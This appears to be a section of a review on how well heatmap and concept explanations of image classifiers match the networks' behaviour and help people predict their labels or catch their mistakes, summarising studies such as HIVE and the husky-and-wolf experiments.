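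In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods to the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks, which ranged from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to several kinds of vision transformer. Two of their measures concern fidelity.

One measure is faithfulness correlation. Nishankar and colleagues ran 20 trials per photograph, each covering 224 randomly chosen values, less than half a percent of the picture. The averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while results for single photographs typically varied by more than 0.2 in either direction. A statistical test found no evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57). Covering so few scattered pixels may change too little, which would agree with the advice to cover patches instead. The researchers limit their conclusion to these settings, which are close to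 the defaults of Quantus, a widely used software package for such tests.

The other measure, the faithfulness estimate, covers 448 values at a time in order of importance and correlates the drops in score with the heatmap's values. A higher estimate is better. The table shows results for seven methods on five of the networks.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B1 |
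|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.138 | −0.050 | 0.159 | 0.307 | 0.114 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.079 | −0.056 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.107 | −0.034 | 0.030 | −0.328 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.229 | 0.013 | 0.052 | −0.093 | 0.149 |
| Occlusion | 0.160 | 0.079 | −0.045 | 0.153 | 0.234 |
| RISE | 0.170 | 0.089 | 0.027 | 0.065 | 0.243 |
| LIME | 0.015 | −0.051 | −0.248 | −0.162 | 0.097 |

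Grad-CAM scored best on ResNet-50, but its score on MaxViT-S was negative. Across all eight networks, the plain gradient came first on four, RISE on three and Grad-CAM on one. LIME had the lowest average of the seven methods. The differences between methods were not quite significant after correcting for the five measures tested (p = 0.055), so this ranking is uncertain.

The researchers replaced every heatmap value with its absolute value, which may have hurt LIME, occlusion and Integrated Gradients. Strong evidence against a label then counted as strong evidence for it, but covering a region that contains such evidence raises the label's score instead of lowering it. Grad-CAM and RISE produce no negative values, so this step did not affect them.

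The study's results on location are clearer. In the "pointing game", a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object. Grad-CAM scored 100% on three of the networks, but the boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, so a random point would also hit more than half the time. The researchers also measured how much of each heatmap lay within the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM's share on the same three networks was only 51% to 60%.

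Agreement with a human-drawn box or outline measures plausibility, not fidelity. A heatmap that correctly showed the wolf classifier's reliance on snow would score badly.

This affects how to read two of the paper's conclusions, because both rest on the pointing game. The first is that methods rank differently on different networks. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean the same ranking everywhere. The second is that slower methods bring little benefit. Occlusion took 11 seconds per picture and Grad-CAM 0.03 seconds, but the pointing game shows only that the extra time did not help occlusion hit the box more often.

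### RISE as a control in industrial inspection

Jia and colleagues asked whether an explanation scores badly because of the network or because of the explanation method. They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, using a collection of 172,950 labelled maps in nine classes. They explained each network with the method that suited its structure. They used Grad-CAM for three of the networks and Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes. They also applied RISE to all four networks as a control, because it treats every network as a black box.

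They repeated the comparison on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of products with and without defects. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better. "Own" stands for the method matched to the network, and the fill is zero except in the column marked "blur".

| Network | Wafers, own | Wafers, own, blur | Wafers, RISE | Products, own | Products, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
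| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

On the wafers, Attention Rollout looked far more faithful than Grad-CAM. RISE beat both and gave similar results for all four networks, so the large differences came mainly from the explanation methods. Jia and colleagues suggest that a method does better the more directly it is based on the operations behind a network's decision.

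Resolution could be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The wafer maps are 64 by 64 pixels, and Grad-CAM's grid for Swin-Tiny has four cells. Attention Rollout uses 256 patches, so it can pick out a small defect, while Grad-CAM can only highlight a quarter of the wafer. The paper acknowledges that directness and resolution vary together in its comparison.

When regions were blurred instead of set to zero, the ResNet18 network with Grad-CAM came first instead of Attention Rollout. A good argument for using zero is that it represents the background on a wafer map, so it removes a defect cleanly, while blurring a small defect may leave enough of it for the network to recognise. However, RISE also sets regions to zero when it builds its heatmaps, so the zero-fill test used the same fill as the method. The paper doesn't report how RISE would have done with blurring.

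On the product photographs, RISE scored worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks tested with Grad-CAM, even though the fill still matched. Finer masks didn't help consistently and made RISE much worse for ViT-Tiny. One possible reason is that these networks only had to tell defective products from good ones, and a product with dark blotches may well look defective. This part of the study used only one training run per network and 200 pictures.

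The product photographs come with outlines of the real defects, so each method's fidelity can be compared with how well it locates them. Attention Rollout had the worst deletion area of the four matched methods but overlapped most with the defects, scoring 0.244 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The other three scored between 0.102 and 0.141.

No ranking of methods holds across these studies. RISE won clearly on wafers but lost on most of the product networks. Grad-CAM was among the best on breast scans and on ResNet-50, but not on several transformers. Averaging the results would not produce a more reliable ranking, because the studies measure different things with different fills. A fidelity score describes one method, with its settings, on one classifier and under one test. Choosing a method for a particular classifier therefore requires testing the candidates on that classifier,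 with more than one fill and with a random order for comparison.

### Similar accuracy, different explanations

Even a perfect fidelity test would apply only to the classifier tested. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) examined whether networks that perform similarly also yield similar explanations. Their networks predict people's ratings of how authentic an AI-generated image looks, rather than its class. Psychologists might hope to learn from such a network which details make an image look real.

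The study used 1,367 images, each rated by 25 people, and six existing networks. It kept the networks' weights fixed and trained only a small added part that turns features into a rating. It ran this training ten times per network, each time with a different random start and different training images. The correlation between the predictions and the average human ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 across networks. Because people's ratings are inconsistent, even a perfect model could reach only about 0.82.

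The researchers then compared heatmaps of the same image. Between the ten versions of one network, average correlations were 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM heatmaps and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME heatmaps. Agreement between different networks was generally weak. For a method that covers small squares of several sizes, the average correlation between networks was close to zero, except for 0.35 between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19.

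Heatmaps can differ because the networks use different evidence, in which case all the heatmaps could be faithful. There is some support for this. People's ratings of authenticity were closely related to their ratings of image quality, and both VGG networks predicted little more than quality. After the researchers accounted for quality, the VGG predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps also differed from the rest.

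The explanation methods may also be at fault. LIME's surrogates had average $R^2$ values between about 0.44 and 0.60, so they missed much of the networks' behaviour. The researchers also combined all 60 trained versions into one model by averaging their predictions. LIME's $R^2$ for the combined model was 0.6 to 0.7, but its heatmaps correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6 with those made by covering small squares of the image. Both methods explained the same model, so differences between networks can't account for the disagreement.

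Different versions of one network produced very similar heatmaps, but those versions all shared the same fixed features. Training whole networks from scratch might have produced more varied heatmaps.

Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a network's success in predicting people's judgments is weak evidence that its heatmaps show what people respond to. Likewise, if an auditor has no access to a company's classifier and trains a substitute with similar accuracy, gradient heatmaps may be faithful to the substitute but misdescribe the company's classifier.

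However, the six networks were alike only in overall accuracy. Averaging all 60 versions raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, well above any single network's, which could not have happened if they had all made the same predictions. The study therefore does not show how much heatmaps would differ between networks that gave the same answer for every image.

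## Do explanations help people predict what the classifier will do?

A fidelity score compares an explanation with the classifier and involves no reader, whereas forward simulation tests whether explanations help people predict the classifier's labels for new pictures. One group studies the classifier's decisions with explanations, and another studies them without. If the first group predicts better, its members learned something about the classifier from the explanations.

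### Why the test hides the explanation

Explanations shown during a test can give away the classifier's answer. Suppose a method tinted the whole picture blue whenever the classifier answered "husky" and red whenever it answered "wolf". After a few examples, people would predict every label correctly from the tint and still not know that the classifier relies on snow. They would do no better than anyone else once the tint was removed. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, therefore show explanations only while people are learning and remove them for the test. *Evaluating Explainable AI* had earlier done the same with tables of data.

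People's knowledge of animals can also distort the result. If a classifier is right about 90% of the pictures, someone who names the animal in each one will predict 90% of the labels without learning anything about the classifier. A fairer test uses a set of pictures that the classifier gets wrong half the time, so that naming the animal predicts only 50% of the labels.

Practice also matters, because someone who sees a set of pictures first without explanations and then with them has had more practice by the second round. Colin and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each participant only one kind of explanation, or none.

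### Huskies, wolves and snow

Later studies built on the husky and wolf experiment in the LIME paper (2016), although its participants did not predict the classifier's decisions and it had no separate comparison group. The experiment used the deliberately bad classifier that relied on snow. The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's decisions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky".

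The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
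| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students must have added the snow to their account, which is too many to attribute to chance. But every student saw the pictures without explanations first. Almost half already suspected the snow then, and some of the others might have noticed it on a second look at the same pictures, even without LIME.

The task was also easy, because the classifier had only two classes and one obvious flaw. It is unclear whether the result would hold for a network with many classes and no planted flaw.

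### Cats and horses

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested heatmaps on a VGG16 network that they had trained further to find 20 kinds of object in photographs. They deliberately kept its accuracy below the best of the time because they wanted to know whether people could learn its strengths and weaknesses.

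The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score back through the layers to the pixels, so it needs access to the weights. The researchers had also tried LIME in pilot studies but dropped it, partly because most participants preferred heatmaps that followed the contours of objects to ones made of segments.

The 64 participants predicted whether the network would find a cat in each of seven new pictures and a horse in each of another seven. With every new picture they saw 12 similar examples from the training data. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and wrongly reported it in three. Half of the participants saw heatmaps for the examples, and half saw the network's detailed scores, so some saw both, some saw only one and some saw neither. Nobody saw a heatmap for the new picture. Participants were paid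 £8, plus 50 pence for each correct prediction.

Participants predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly with heatmaps and 55.1% without them (p = 0.045). Over 14 pictures, the difference is less than one extra correct answer per person.

The heatmaps did influence what people noticed. Participants also listed features they thought the network used or ignored, and those with heatmaps mentioned more of the kind that heatmaps highlight. Alqaraawi and colleagues show why this may not be enough to predict the network's output. In one photograph that the network correctly labelled "train", the heatmap highlighted the rails. In another, which contained no train, the network produced the same label, and the heatmap highlighted lines that looked like rails. A reader can learn from these two pictures that rails matter, but not how clear they must be for the network to produce that label. The researchers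 conclude that the field should look beyond explanations of single decisions.

### Six methods on three tasks

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and occlusion on three tasks, each with two classes:

- **Husky or wolf:** The classifier was an Inception network that relied on the background, as in the LIME paper. It was wrong about half of the pictures shown.
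- **Leaves:** The classifier distinguished leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae (the birch family) and Celastraceae. The researchers chose families that people can't tell apart by the leaf's shape, so participants had to discover subtler features, such as veins and edges.
- **Kit fox or red fox:** The classifier was a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, which often confused these two species. It was again wrong about half of the pictures shown.

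In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's labels and, depending on their group, an explanation. They then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new pictures without explanations. The five examples stayed available during the test so that people didn't have to rely on memory. Nobody saw the correct labels.

One group saw no explanations. A control group saw heatmaps that marked the parts of a picture that stand out to the eye, regardless of the classifier. This control matters because any added picture, even an uninformative one, might make people pay more attention.

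The researchers excluded people who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or a simple attention check, in which one of the test pictures was also an example still available on the screen. This left 723 people, or about 30 per group on each task.

The result is a utility score. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for a new picture and $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the label that a person predicts after studying $K$ pictures with explanations, then

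$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

where $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the same pictures without explanations. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The overall score combines the three rounds. For example, people who had studied huskies and wolves with Grad-CAM predicted 82.5% of the labels on average, and people without explanations predicted 61.6%, which gives a utility of 1.34.

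An asterisk in the table marks a result significantly better than no explanation.

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uninformative heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
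| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

After only five examples of huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6% of the classifier's labels, compared with 55.7% for people who had seen no explanations. This is stronger evidence than the LIME experiment, because different people were in each group and they had to apply what they had learned to new pictures.

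On the leaves, people without explanations already predicted 75% of the labels, so even perfect predictions would have given a utility of only 1.33. The best methods raised accuracy to about 85%. The plain gradient tied for last among the six methods on huskies and wolves but tied for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on how large the evidence is in the image. A plain gradient breaks a large area such as snow into scattered dots, which people find hard to see as a single area, but it may show a thin leaf vein well. SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant benefit on both tasks.

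No method helped with the foxes. A small benefit could go undetected in groups of 30, but none of the six scores was above 1.00, so there is no sign of one.

The uninformative heatmaps scored slightly below 1 on two tasks, which the researchers take as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, since the group shown these heatmaps did slightly better on the leaves task than the group without explanations, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two groups on any task. The control does show that the better methods didn't help simply by giving people something extra to look at.

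Occlusion is the only one of the six methods that an auditor could use with a classifier's outputs alone, because it needs no gradients. It helped significantly on one of the three tasks. The experiment did not include LIME, SHAP or RISE, so its results may not hold for them. LIMEtree's small pilot study included LIME, but it didn't ask people to predict the label of a new picture.

### Why did nothing help with the foxes?

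Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons, one of which was that the heatmaps for the fox classifier were less faithful. They measured fidelity with the deletion test and compared it with the utility scores for all methods and tasks. The fox heatmaps were not noticeably less faithful than the others. On the huskies and leaves, some of the least useful methods were among the best by the deletion test. Overall, fidelity and utility were only weakly related, and the relation was possibly negative.

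A good deletion score is no reason to expect an explanation to help people. Fidelity may still matter, because the deletion test measures it imperfectly. Finding out whether it does would take an experiment that varies how correct the explanations are while keeping their form the same.

Another possible reason was that the heatmaps were too complicated. The researchers estimated complexity by how well a heatmap compresses as a JPEG, since simpler images make smaller files. Simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful on huskies and wolves, but the pattern was inconclusive on the leaves. The fox heatmaps were no more complicated than the rest. The time participants took did not predict utility either.

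The remaining hypothesis was that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a heatmap marks a fox's ears, the reader still doesn't know whether the network responds to their length, shape or colour. Location is enough to tell huskies from wolves, because the marked regions show snow in one class and grass in the other, but it doesn't help with two kinds of fox whose ears look much the same.

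To test this, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. They used LPIPS, which approximates human judgments of similarity using neural network features. The heatmaps were less useful the more alike the regions were. For the foxes, the similarity was high with every method.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of points on the graph suggests. There were six methods but only three tasks, and the similarity differed mainly between tasks. The fox task also differed from the others in its network, pictures and the kind of mistakes the network made, and any of these could have made the task harder.

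### A comparison that includes LIME

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) partly filled the gap left by the missing LIME condition. The researchers recruited 166 graduates in information or communication technology and gave each heatmaps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backprop. They measured understanding by how well participants could estimate the classifier's accuracy on a class of images and predict which images it would classify correctly.

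Grad-CAM helped people most. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that Guided Backprop would do best, because people might find edges easier to perceive than surfaces. Guided Backprop did score best on mathematical measures of quality, but participants did not perform best with it. The three groups did not differ in their trust or their satisfaction with the explanations, so asking for opinions alone would have missed the difference in performance.

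All three groups saw heatmaps, so the study can't show whether LIME was better than no explanation. It supports only the conclusion that Grad-CAM was more useful than LIME for these tasks. Kares and colleagues describe one earlier comparison in which Grad-CAM beat LIME in a game, and another in which people predicted about equally well with both, though the second had only 20 participants, who made five predictions per condition.

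An auditor who has only a classifier's outputs can't use Grad-CAM, and these studies don't directly measure how much LIME would help instead.

### From places to concepts

If heatmaps fail because they don't show what the evidence is, an explanation that does show it should help with the foxes. Fel (2024), one of the researchers behind the utility experiment, takes this approach in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*. The thesis presents CRAFT, which automatically extracts the visual concepts a network uses, such as a recurring part of an animal, and estimates how important each one is.

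Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, tested CRAFT, the older concept method ACE and their own method, VisionLogic, with the same protocol. VisionLogic reads the inside of the network, so it is not model-agnostic. It starts from the final layer, which computes the logit of each class $k$ as a weighted sum of features:

$$F_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\, z_j(x)$$

Here $z_j(x)$ is the value of feature $j$ for the image, $W_{kj}$ is its weight for the class, and $b_k$ is a constant. VisionLogic adds the features one at a time, starting with the one that contributes most to the predicted class, and stops as soon as the partial sums give the network's original label.

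Suppose three features add 5, 2 and 1 to the logit for "wolf", and 6, 0 and 1 to the logit for "husky", and the constants are zero. The totals are 8 and 7, so the label is "wolf". With only the first feature, "husky" leads by 6 to 5. With the first two, "wolf" leads by 7 to 6, so VisionLogic keeps these two features and leaves out the last. In practice, VisionLogic typically needs one feature per picture for ResNet-50 and three for a standard vision transformer.

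VisionLogic then searches for the part of the image that each feature responds to. It draws boxes around the brightest areas of that feature's Grad-CAM heatmap, blurs the image inside them and checks whether the feature falls below a threshold. If it doesn't, the method includes weaker areas of the heatmap and repeats the test.

This check is less demanding than it sounds. In a test on 100 pictures with ResNet-50, the search found suitable boxes for 90% of the features, but randomly placed rectangles of about the same size also worked for 81% of the features. The boxes typically covered 46% of the picture. Blurring almost any region that large may remove some of the evidence, so a box may not show much about where the evidence is.

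Geng and colleagues analysed results from 465 participants, each of whom saw explanations from one of the three methods, no explanations, or uninformative heatmaps as a control. They replaced the leaves, which were no longer available, with otters and beavers. They also gave people more examples to study, with 5, 10 and 15 in the three rounds. The last row of the table shows what the utility would have been if every prediction had been correct, calculated from the accuracy of the group without explanations.

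| | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 68% | 89% | 86% |
| Uninformative heatmap | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Highest possible utility | 1.47 | 1.12 | 1.17 |

VisionLogic was significantly better than no explanation only for huskies and wolves (p = 0.03). For otters and beavers, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.16). Only 18 people studied otters and beavers with VisionLogic. They predicted 98% of the labels correctly, but the 22 who saw no explanations already predicted 89%.

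None of the three concept methods improved people's predictions for the foxes, and Geng and colleagues note that earlier work on CRAFT had found the same. This counts against the idea that heatmaps fail on the foxes only because they don't show concepts, but it isn't decisive.

The participants saw every method's concepts as boxes drawn on the pictures. Like a heatmap, a box around a fox's ears marks a location. Someone who compares many boxes for the same feature may work out what they have in common, but the explanation doesn't name it. The study therefore tested a way of choosing regions more than a way of describing what is in them.

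The classifier's labels for the fox pictures also seem to have been much easier to predict than those in the earlier experiment. After five examples without explanations, people predicted 84% of the labels correctly, compared with 59% in the study by Colin and colleagues. In that study, the classifier was wrong about half of the pictures, so naming the right species would have scored only about 50%. The 84% accuracy suggests that this was less of a problem with the fox pictures, and it left less room for explanations to improve predictions.

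The two sets of utility scores can't show whether concepts are better than heatmaps. Grad-CAM's score of 1.34 for huskies and wolves is higher than VisionLogic's 1.25, but the studies used different participants, pictures and numbers of examples, and no group in the newer study saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM or occlusion.

### Recognising a concept

Some newer studies also measure performance, but on tasks other than predicting the label. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence in words as well as showing where it is. A language model proposes attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model finds them in photographs. ConEx then uses the classifier's inner features and layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate where each attribute appears and how much it contributes.

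In their experiment, 58 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five concepts of the same class, each illustrated by typical examples. They could select up to three answers or none.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts that people found recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

MCD is another method that extracts concepts from a network's features. People found more of its concepts recognisable than ACE's but matched far fewer of them correctly, so evidently people can feel that a concept makes sense without being able to find it again.

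ConEx led on both measures, and its lead in correct matches was statistically significant. Its concepts have an advantage because they start out as phrases that people already use. A network that relied on something without an ordinary name, such as a texture in the background, would be harder to describe. All five choices also came from the same class, so participants never had to tell one label from another. Someone could match every beak correctly without knowing which label the network will give the next bird.

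Elisha and colleagues did not run a forward simulation test of ConEx. Such a test would be informative because ConEx attaches words to regions, which comes closer than VisionLogic's boxes to supplying the "what" that heatmaps lack.

### Reading a sketch

Drawings can also show what the evidence looks like. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) explains a classifier of facial expressions with sketches of 24 strokes. The strokes emphasise features that the classifier associates with an expression, such as raised eyebrows or a wrinkled nose.

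In the main study, 176 people saw pictures for between 33 and 167 milliseconds and chose which of six expressions each one conveyed, along with up to three facial movements. The pictures were photographs, simple outline drawings, sketches from SketchXplain and from an earlier method, Grad-CAM heatmaps on their own, and photographs with only the highlighted areas visible. The researchers measured how often the chosen expression matched the classifier's label, which would happen about 17% of the time by guessing.

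Heatmaps without the photograph did worst, which is unsurprising because a coloured blob doesn't show a face. When people saw an image for 33 milliseconds, they matched the classifier's label significantly more often with SketchXplain than with the photograph, though the simple outlines also did better than the photograph. With longer exposures, SketchXplain helped people name the facial movements more than any other explanation that didn't contain parts of the photograph.

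The study shows that a sketch can convey a label quickly. It does not show that people learned how the classifier works, and Zhang and colleagues themselves distinguish their task from forward simulation. The participants had the explanation in front of them when they answered. SketchXplain also adjusts its strokes to make the sketch resemble both the photograph and the classifier's label:

$$L = -\cos(\hat{z}_s, \hat{z}_x) - \lambda_t \cos(\hat{z}_s, \hat{z}_y) + \lambda_\kappa\, \kappa(\hat{s}_x)$$

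In this formula, $\hat{z}_s$, $\hat{z}_x$ and $\hat{z}_y$ are lists of numbers representing the sketch, the photograph and the label. The method minimises $L$, so the first two terms reward resemblance and the last penalises sharply curved strokes. The second term pulls the sketch towards the label even if the label is wrong. If the classifier called a neutral face "happy", the sketch could look happier than the photograph, and people would guess the classifier's label more often without understanding why it chose that label. The tinted husky pictures would improve people's guesses in the same way.

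## Do explanations help people notice that the classifier is wrong?

Someone who can predict a classifier's output perfectly may still miss its mistakes. A person who knows that a classifier relies on snow can predict that it will label a snowy picture "wolf", but has to look at the animal to tell whether the label is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a paper on language models, similarly distinguishes explanations that help people predict a model's output from those that help them judge whether an answer is correct, which is the decision users face in practice.

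A persuasive explanation can do harm here by making people accept labels that they would otherwise have questioned. Suppose a classifier is right with probability $p$, and people accept a share $a_R$ of its right labels and a share $a_W$ of its wrong ones. The share of labels that they judge correctly is

$$A = p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W)$$

If an explanation raises the shares of correct and wrong labels that people accept by the same amount $d$, their accuracy at judging the labels changes by $(2p-1)\,d$, where $p$ is the share of labels that are correct. When the classifier is right 90% of the time, a ten-point rise in acceptance raises accuracy by eight points, even though people miss more of the classifier's mistakes. Accuracy stays the same if half of the labels are wrong, and falls if two thirds are wrong. Readers therefore need to know the share of wrong labels to interpret an accuracy figure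 from such an experiment.

Researchers call accepting a model's wrong answers over-reliance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model was competent, without judging what the explanation contained. When the model was wrong, they did best with the explanations they liked and trusted least.

### Belief in wrong labels

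In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) ran 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 50 participants each, 950 people in all. They tested Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. BagNet is a network that scores small regions of a picture separately and adds up the scores, and its heatmap shows the score for each region. They used all four methods to explain labels for the CUB bird photographs, and also used Grad-CAM and BagNet for ImageNet.

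In the agreement task, each person saw ten pictures, five of them misclassified. Each picture came with one prediction and its explanation, and people rated how confident they were that the prediction was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the classes so that people had to use the explanation instead of their knowledge of birds.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference in points |
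|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But no group judged predictions without explanations, because with the class names hidden they would have had no basis for judging. The study therefore can't show that the explanations made people more trusting, only that they did little to help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, especially Grad-CAM and ProtoTree on birds.

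In another version of the *HIVE* study, people also saw three example pictures of the predicted class. According to the supplementary material, this raised average accuracy by 5.3 points for Grad-CAM and 7.1 for BagNet, but people still believed most of the wrong predictions.

Participants nevertheless valued explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

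### Why people struggled with the prototypes

HIVE's other task, the distinction task, showed people explanations for four possible classes and asked them to pick the correct class, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. People picked the correct class 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Kim and colleagues used only pictures that these prototype networks had classified correctly, so the scores don't show how well people would catch a mistake.

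Unfamiliarity with decision trees doesn't seem to explain the low ProtoTree score, since participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree correctly. In another version of the agreement task, participants looked for the first step in ProtoTree's reasoning that they disagreed with. They judged only 52.8% of its predictions correctly, not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance.

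People's ratings of how alike two patches were did not match the networks' similarity scores. ProtoTree's scores had a correlation of just 0.06 with people's ratings, and ProtoPNet's showed no significant relationship with them either. But people understood that similarity was supposed to determine the label, and they used their own ratings consistently. With ProtoPNet, they gave the prototypes of the class they judged correct an average of 2.9 out of 4, and those of classes they rejected about 2.

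One objection is that HIVE tested altered versions of the explanations. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues removed the similarity scores, weights and heatmaps, shuffled the prototypes, and included explanations for at most four of the 200 classes. They also hid the scores for ProtoTree. In its distinction task, people made only the last two decisions in a tree that could require up to ten.

They had practical reasons for these changes. People in pilot studies found the full tree overwhelming, and nobody could reasonably review ProtoPNet's explanations for 200 species. Displaying the scores or sorting the prototypes by similarity could also have influenced people's own ratings.

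The objection somewhat weakens the accuracy figures, because ProtoPNet's scores and weights determine its label and people might have judged better if they had seen them. It matters less for the correlation of 0.06, which compares people's and the network's judgments of the same matches. Showing people more also has a risk, because workers in the study by Davoodi and colleagues could predict the network's choice from the class numbers and confidence values alone.

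### The true label and the network's label

For Grad-CAM and BagNet, the distinction task included misclassified pictures. People also picked the class they thought the network had chosen. On the bird photographs, they did as follows:

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network right: picked the true class | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Network right: picked the network's choice | 69.2% | 50.4% |
| Network wrong: picked the true class | 26.4% | 32.0% |
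| Network wrong: picked the network's choice | 53.6% | 30.0% |

When the network is right, the species it chose is also the true species, so anyone who picks the most convincing heatmap will do well on both questions. The 71.2% for Grad-CAM therefore doesn't show that people could recognise the true species. When the network was wrong, people using Grad-CAM identified its choice about half the time but found the true species barely more often than by guessing.

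The figures for the network's choice may somewhat overstate how well Grad-CAM helps people identify that choice. Kim and colleagues scaled the four heatmaps together, which preserved differences in brightness that could hint at the network's choice. BagNet always chooses the class whose heatmap has the highest total, yet people often failed to pick it out. On ImageNet, people identified the true class for only 30.0% of misclassified pictures with Grad-CAM and 26.0% with BagNet.

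### Guessing which mistake the classifier made

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told 150 workers that a classifier had mislabeled an image and asked them to guess the wrong label. The workers saw an ImageNet picture, its correct label and five options. One option was the classifier's wrong label, and the other four were drawn at random from the remaining classes. Some workers also saw five heatmaps: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from extremal perturbations with masks of different sizes.

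In the first experiment, people guessed 81% of the labels correctly without heatmaps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different pictures, and many workers took part in both. Shen and Huang then ran a stricter experiment that used the same 200 new pictures in both conditions, with a separate group of workers for each. Accuracy fell again, from 73% without heatmaps to 63% with them.

| Likely cause of the mistake (second experiment) | Pictures | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
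|---|---|---|---|
| The object resembles another class | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The network relied on the background or context | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The network labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The reference label may be wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

The drops in the first two rows were statistically significant, and the small gains in the third and fourth were not. The second row is surprising because heatmaps should help most when a network relies on the background, as they seemed to with huskies and snow. In one such case, the network labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although no curtain was visible. But the second row covers only 18 pictures, and the researchers assigned the causes by inspecting the pictures themselves.

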